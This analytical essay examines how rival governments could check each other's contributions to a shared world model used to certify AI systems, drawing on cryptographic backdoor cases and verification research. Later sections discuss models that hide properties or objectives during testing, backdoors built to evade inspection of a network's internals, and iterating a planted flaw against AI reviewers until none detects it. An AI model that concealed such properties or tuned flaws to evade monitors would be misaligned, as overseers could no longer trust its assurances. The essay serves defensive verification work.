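The Lean benchmarks contained hundreds of proven defects, presumably all accidental. Wang and colleagues note that unsafe predictions can come from incomplete data or deliberate manipulation. After years of investigation, outsiders still can't tell whether Juniper's misplaced loop counter was a mistake. A flaw alone is therefore weak evidence of its author's intentions, and an unjustified accusation could end the cooperation.

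Governments can protect themselves without knowing whether a contributor left a cause out of a world model by mistake or on purpose, because the danger and the correction are the same either way. NIST's staff eventually reached a similar view of the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG.

Intentions matter more when governments decide whether to keep accepting a party's contributions. A pattern of errors is better evidence of intent than a single error. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the contributor, the chance that ten would all help it would be 1 in 1,024. In practice, honest errors are less evenly balanced, because engineers know their own country's equipment best and may sincerely consider it safer. A pattern of errors that help the contributor would therefore justify closer inspection but wouldn't prove sabotage.

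### How far conservative models help

A conservative world model errs on the side of including too many possible outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, that it could list a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting one, and the proof would have to cover them all. This leaves less room for a permissive flaw, because the contributor can't rely on a favourable prediction.

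In the plant example, a conservative model would assume nothing about how the two failures are related. The two devices can't fail together more often than either one fails, so the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. That bound is ten times the limit, so the verifier would refuse the certificate despite the contributor's omission.

But the rule would also reject a plant with two separate supplies and a true risk of 1 in a million. To pass, at least one device would have to be ten times as reliable, which might be too expensive. Governments would then want to allow exceptions for safeguards that really are independent, and somebody would have to supply evidence of that independence. A contributor who supplied it would regain much of the freedom the rule had removed.

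Conservatism also makes restrictive flaws easier to hide. A contributor who exaggerates the failure rate of a rival's equipment can present the figure as a sensible precaution, and the more caution the rules demand, the harder it is to object. One partial remedy is to require the same margin for everyone's equipment, so that a contributor who inflates a rival's risks must also inflate its own. This works only if the model has comparable categories for both parties' equipment, and the contributor may have defined those categories.

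## How rival governments could check each other's contributions

Conservative margins limit what a contributor can gain from a flaw, but they don't reveal the flaw. Governments that shared a world model would also have to examine each other's contributions directly. No government has ever had to do this, so the checks described here come from cryptography, software engineering and arms control, and their value for a world model is mostly inferred.

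### A published derivation for every parameter

A contributor can publish how it arrived at each number it contributes, including the original records, the calculation and the alternatives it rejected. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend the same for security devices on AI chips that rival states would all have to trust. They cite DES and Dual_EC_DRBG as standards in which people suspected the NSA of hiding weaknesses. They think an ulterior motive would show because the designer couldn't justify the choice over the alternatives.

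Where several choices are defensible, a government can justify whichever one suits it. The BADA55 team could have given a respectable reason for any of about a million ways to generate a curve. Governments can remove much of this freedom by agreeing on a rule before anyone sees the records, such as setting every failure rate at its upper 95 percent confidence limit. A valve that failed 3 times in 3,000 shutdowns would then get a rate of about 1 in 390, whoever did the calculation.

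Checking how each number was derived catches numbers without a source and slanted calculations. It doesn't catch invented records, nor does it catch causes left out of the model, which have no parameter to explain. The work is mostly clerical if contributors keep their records from the start. Some derivations may be too sensitive to publish, as IBM's reasons for the DES tables were. Reviewers should then treat the number as unexplained and test it another way.

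### Re-estimation from a rival's own data

A government that uses the same type of valve can compare the contributor's figure with its own records. This works well for detecting large errors. Suppose the contributor gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. In 5,000 shutdowns, the government should see about five failures, compared with an average of 0.5 if the contributor's figure were correct. Three or more failures would be good evidence against the figure, and at the true rate the government has an 88 percent chance of seeing that many.

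Small errors are much harder to detect. If the contributor has lowered the rate by 10 percent, the government needs about 580 failures, or 580,000 shutdowns, for an 80 percent chance of noticing (with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm). Yet 20 such reductions multiplied together cut a risk estimate to about an eighth of its correct value. The government can detect these errors with less data on each device by testing all of a contributor's numbers together. If 20 figures are each 10 percent too low, about 29 failures of each device are enough, because the errors are all in the same direction.

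Governments can learn little from re-estimation about events too rare to appear in anyone's records, or about a cause of failure that two devices share if they test each device separately. If only the contributor owns the equipment, rivals cannot re-estimate anything unless they are allowed to visit and measure it. Arms control offers precedents for such visits. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* also describes the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed can inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Visiting engineers could measure failure rates on similar terms, though they would still learn something about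 the plant.

### Independent rebuilding of the model

A second team can build its own model without seeing the first, and both sides can then look for situations where the two models give different results. This is probably the best way to find an omitted cause or a category that is too coarse, since the second team may include, for example, a power supply that the first left out. It also takes the most work of any check because the modelling is done twice.

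Teams that work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 students independently wrote a program to the same specification. Tests on a million inputs showed that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Teams from rival countries might have less in common and would have a stronger motive to look for each other's errors, but they may still learn from the same textbooks and accident reports.

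Aarne and Petrie describe a hardware version of the idea. Two blocs each build a security chip to the same specification, all data passes through both chips, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. Countries outside the blocs can trust the device too, provided the blocs don't collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the overhead from, say, 5 percent of the AI chip's cost to 10 percent. World models are harder to duplicate in this way because two models of a power grid will never agree exactly, whereas two chips built to the same specification should. Governments would therefore have to decide how large a difference matters.

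Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the protective casing for the other's chips, so that the builder wants it to be strong. Under the same arrangement for world models, each government would model its rival's equipment. It would have no reason to understate the dangers, but it could exaggerate them. Aarne and Petrie reject the arrangement for the security processor itself on similar grounds, because one bloc could deliberately build in flaws that let it restrict the other's chips.

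### Sensitivity analysis

A large model may contain far more constants than anyone can investigate. Sensitivity analysis can be used to find the ones a particular certificate depends on. The analyst changes one constant at a time and records how far it can move before the proof fails. Reviewers then concentrate on the constants for which a small change makes the proof fail.

The chemical plant with two safeguards shows how this can go wrong. Either device's failure rate could rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 before the calculated risk reached the limit, so an analyst would conclude that neither rate matters much. The flaw was that the model omitted the power supply and so had no constant for it.

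Reliability engineers often deal with this by adding one. They assume that a fraction β of each device's failures comes from something that disables both devices. If each device fails with probability p, the risk that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 1,000, the risk reaches the limit of 1 in 10,000 when β is just under 10 percent. The contributor had in effect set β to zero, but it was 50 percent in the real plant. Reviewers who ran this calculation would know to demand evidence that fewer than one failure in ten has a shared cause.

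The analysis therefore has to vary the assumptions built into the model's structure as well as its visible numbers. It also has to vary several numbers at once, or it will miss 20 small reductions that matter only in combination. The amount of computation grows quickly, since 1,000 constants make 499,500 pairs. The method is just as useful to a government whose system has failed, because it identifies the constants that caused the refusal.

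### Jointly generated randomness

Some numbers in a shared model, such as the seed for training a neural network, can take any value, so governments can generate them together. Each government publishes the hash of a secret random number and reveals the number once all the hashes are public. They then XOR the numbers together to get the seed. As in Zcash's ceremony, one honest participant is enough to keep the others from choosing the result. The procedure requires almost no computation, and it prevents backdoors that require the contributor to choose the randomness.

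A party that dislikes the result can refuse to reveal its number. If the others then leave that number out, the party has still been able to choose between two results, so the rules should penalize refusal.

Governments can't use this method to set a failure rate, which has to match reality, but they can use it to choose which failure rates to audit. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every 1,000 finished chips at random. If a batch contains 1,000 compromised chips, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. A contributor to a world model may need only one bad entry to cheat, whereas cheating with hardware may take many bad chips. If reviewers investigate a random tenth of the entries, they have a 65 percent chance of examining at least one of ten planted flaws, but only a 10 percent chance of examining the flaw if there is just one.

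### Separately written proof checkers

Every government can write its own program for checking certificates. Of the checks on software, this one takes the least work because the core of a checker is small, and two teams are unlikely to make the same exploitable mistake in it. When Claude produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, Anthropic also ran the proof through a second implementation of Lean's core.

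The checker must also confirm that the proof establishes the right theorem. Lean can accept a file even if someone has weakened the theorem's statement or added a convenient axiom. In *Updates*, a blog post about AI-written proofs, gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers about trusting a proof merely because it compiles. The blogger's template keeps the theorem statements in a separate folder and uses two tools to compare the finished proofs with them. In a shared system, the governments would hold that folder, and the party seeking a certificate would supply only the proofs.

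Each government should also run the whole check itself. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* describes a review by the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi that found thirteen issues in cryptographic libraries advertised as formally verified. Kobeissi calls the problem "verification theatre". It can arise without intent to deceive, for example when a project's default settings skip some of the proofs.

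Separate checkers catch forged certificates and faulty tools, but they don't catch flaws in the model or the specification. The proofs for the operating system kernel seL4 extend down to the binary code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. But Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the proofs, acknowledges that users may have expectations the proved properties don't capture.

### Fresh review of every amendment

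NIST's 2007 revision of Dual_EC_DRBG showed that reviewers should test what an amendment does, whatever reason the contributor gives for it. A practical test is to check every existing certificate and a large set of past refusals against both the old and new versions. The contributor then has to explain each result that changes. This test won't reveal an exception written for a system that nobody has submitted yet, so reviewers also need to invent new cases.

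*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests requiring a set number of the parties to approve each update to a shared device. Changes to the whole system might need a supermajority, while parameter changes within an agreed range might need only a smaller majority. That saves time, but it is risky for a world model, where small parameter changes are an obvious way to introduce a flaw. Ten successive 10 percent cuts to a failure rate each look minor, but together they reduce it to 35 percent of its original value. Reviewers should therefore compare each proposed version with the first approved version as well as the latest one.

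Reviewing every amendment is ongoing work for experts. Governments could limit this work by accepting amendments only at fixed intervals, except for urgent repairs.

### Requiring a system to pass every party's model

Each government might also keep its own world model, as davidad suggested, and let an AI system act only if the action is shown to be safe under every government's model. Each government would then be at least as well protected as by its own model alone, because an action not shown to be safe under that model would be blocked even if a rival's model were flawed.

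The disadvantage is that refusals add up. If each of n models wrongly rejects 10 percent of safe actions, and does so independently, at least one of them rejects a share of

1 − 0.9^n

The last column of the table supposes that each model also overlooks 20 percent of dangerous actions, again independently.

| Models | Safe actions refused | Safe ten-step plans that pass | Dangerous actions that pass |
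|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

A system that can choose among many safe actions may tolerate a refusal rate of 41 percent, because it can try another action when one is refused, but a plan that needs ten particular steps will almost never get all of them approved by all five models.

Real models wouldn't be independent. If they share parts from a common library, they will miss many of the same dangers, so the last column is too optimistic. They will also refuse many of the same safe actions, so the other figures are too pessimistic.

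If a government plants a flaw that makes its model miss a particular danger, that model effectively no longer counts as a check on it. With five models, this leaves four, and 0.16 percent of such dangers pass instead of 0.03 percent. With two models, the victim is left with only its own, and 20 percent pass.

The unanimity rule makes restrictive flaws more powerful, because any government can block a rival's system by making its own model too strict. Requiring approval from only four of the five models cuts wrongful refusals to 8 percent but lets 0.7 percent of dangerous actions through. The majority could then also overrule the one government that knows about a particular danger, and four allied governments could ignore the fifth.

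A better response is to keep the unanimity requirement but make governments justify their refusals. A government whose model rejects a system would have to produce a counterexample, a specific sequence of events that ends in harm. The other governments could then check whether the sequence is physically possible and where its probabilities come from. A refusal without a counterexample would lapse after a fixed time. A government could still refuse in bad faith, but those it blocked would have a specific claim to disprove.

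Contributions are harder to check when they must stay secret, as a government's model of its own power grid might, since it may show an enemy where to attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that runs an agreed program on several parties' encrypted data and releases only an agreed result, such as a pass or a fail. Existing versions are probably vulnerable to a capable state. Even a secure version would reveal a little about the hidden model with each answer, so a rival could gradually map the model by submitting thousands of slightly different systems. Keeping the reason for a fail secret would also prevent anyone from challenging it.

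### Institutional rules

Technical checks achieve little if the institution can ignore their results, as NIST did when it kept the NSA's points. The history of Dual_EC_DRBG suggests several rules that rivals should agree on before exchanging any models.

First, no certificate should depend on constants that only one party may supply, as certificates for Dual_EC_DRBG did. Any government should have the right to propose an alternative value for a parameter contributed to a world model, and the certificate should have to hold for both values. Otherwise, governments would choose values that helped their own systems pass. With this rule, an alternative value can only make the test stricter. To discourage exaggeration, the government proposing it should also have to publish how it derived the value.

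Contributors should also be required to answer objections on the public record by a deadline. The ISO committee that considered Simon and Speck came close to this when it counted unanswered questions as continuing opposition. If a contributor does not answer adequately, a conservative bound could replace the disputed part. Governments could abuse this rule by overwhelming a rival with objections, especially now that AI can write thousands of them. Reviewers could use sensitivity analysis to identify the objections that would change a certificate's outcome and deal with those first.

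Finally, the parties need a quicker procedure for withdrawing a part of the model than NIST had for Dual_EC_DRBG. Governments should be able to suspend a part once someone shows that it could hide a serious flaw, even without proof that anyone planted one. They also need a replacement ready, or they will be tempted to keep the suspect part. Aarne and Petrie consider rules for AI chips that expire unless the parties renew them, with a basic set of rules as a fallback. A suspension should apply equally to the certificates of the government that requests it, so that no government can use one against a rival without being affected itself.

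A public withdrawal might show attackers where the flaw is. Zcash's developers kept a flaw secret for months for this reason, but rival governments would probably not accept one of them keeping such a secret from the others. A confidential notice to every government, followed by publication on a fixed date, seems a reasonable compromise.

### Research on verifying AI agreements

Most research on verifying AI agreements asks whether a country is keeping to the rules and takes the rules themselves as given. Baker and colleagues consider rules for large-scale AI, which they define as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide verification into four tasks:

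- confirm that a country used its chips as it declared
- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the required properties
- confirm that known data centres did no other large-scale work
- confirm that there are no hidden data centres

A government that cheats will choose whichever of these tasks is easiest to defeat. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of detecting cheating on three of the tasks and a 20 percent chance on the fourth, their overall chance of detecting it is about 20 percent.

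They then describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

| Layer | Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips record what they run | Untrusted suppliers, and severe security problems |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
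| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments check the declared workload | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments spy on each other's compliance | Hard for third parties to verify |

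The last three could start fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the others until the technology improves. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they surveyed would need years of development. They suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine secret material and report only its conclusion. That would solve much of the secrecy problem, but the governments would first have to agree on an AI system that neither had tampered with.

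These layers help check whether the system a country runs is the one it had certified, which proof certificates don't show. They don't establish that the world model is right, and Baker and colleagues say that writing effective rules is a separate, unsolved problem. The layers that rely on people might still expose deliberate sabotage, just as a leak finally led NIST to withdraw Dual_EC_DRBG. But planting a false failure rate may take only one or two accomplices, far fewer than hiding a violation that uses thousands of chips.

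*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that a rival could hide "verification backdoors" in jointly built tools and use them to fake compliance. It suggests open development, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise concludes that shared devices would have to be fully open source. But the first paper considers cooperation on written protocols safer, because it gives rivals no direct access to AI systems and so no direct way to do harm. Its only caveat is that states use standards to advance their own interests. Dual_EC_DRBG is a strong counterexample, because the trapdoor was in the written standard itself and other people's products inherited it by implementing the standard.

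*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines 21 laws, guidelines and other AI frameworks. Seth and Sankarapu argue that many of these call for evidence that a system has no hidden objectives, which tests of its outputs can't provide. A model that hides a property during testing produces the same results as a model that never had it. Statistical tests of Dual_EC_DRBG failed to reveal its backdoor for much the same reason. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a system has a certain capability or is biased against some group.

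Seth and Sankarapu also want inspectors to examine a model's internal workings. In one study they cite, simple detectors trained on these internals caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. If only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 percent of the alarms would still be false. Seth and Sankarapu say such methods are not yet mature enough. A contributor who planted a backdoor in a neural network inside a shared world model might also use a construction designed to withstand this kind of inspection. It would be safer to keep rivals' networks out of any part of the model that a certificate depends on.

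### What AI adds to review

AI has made proving things about software much less work. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned 239 of them into theorems that the compiled program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this took a few weeks.

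For comparison, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that the seL4 proofs took 20 person-years. This makes the new work look somewhat better than it is, because the seL4 team proved that its kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. The new proofs also rely on a mathematical description of the processor and of Linux, which serves as a small world model. Anthropic released previously unpublished trusted components and invited others to verify the work, which is roughly what rivals would need from each other.

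In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the main security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people still have to trust. Reviewers can therefore leave about 250 lines of proof to a machine for each line they read. Proofs that depend on a world model would save reviewers much less work, because people must also review the model, which could be far longer than 26,000 lines.

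Tolmach and Klaus write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. AI can help there too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find errors that break the unwritten rules of how a program should behave but don't crash it. Ordinary tools seldom notice such errors, and the simplest of the four methods worked best. A cause omitted from a world model is a similar error, since nothing crashes when it is missing. It may be harder to find, though, because the reviewer has to know about the physical plant as well as the text of the model.

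AI review can also produce more findings than people can handle. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that an AI model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 software projects, and that confirming and fixing them became the new bottleneck. Governments reviewing a shared model would face the same problem, and they might also disagree about which findings were real.

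A saboteur can use the same tools. Anthropic writes that the improvements that made its Mythos Preview model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A contributor can run the reviewers' tools on its own draft before submitting it and keep changing the flaw until no tool notices it, as in the BADA55 search, but with an AI reviewer in place of the public. Suppose reviewers had a 94.5 percent chance of catching each disguised version, independently of the others. That is the rate claimcheck's best method achieved in Dafny. A contributor would then need about 18 attempts on average to get one version through, and would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

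Reviewers can use tools that the contributor can't test against, which makes it harder for the contributor to find a flaw they will miss. They might keep some of their methods private, or choose among many AI models at random after the contribution arrives. They can also repeat the review whenever a better model appears, which is how the flaw in Zcash's Orchard came to light. The contributor can't test against a model that doesn't exist yet, but it may exploit the flaw for years before that model appears.
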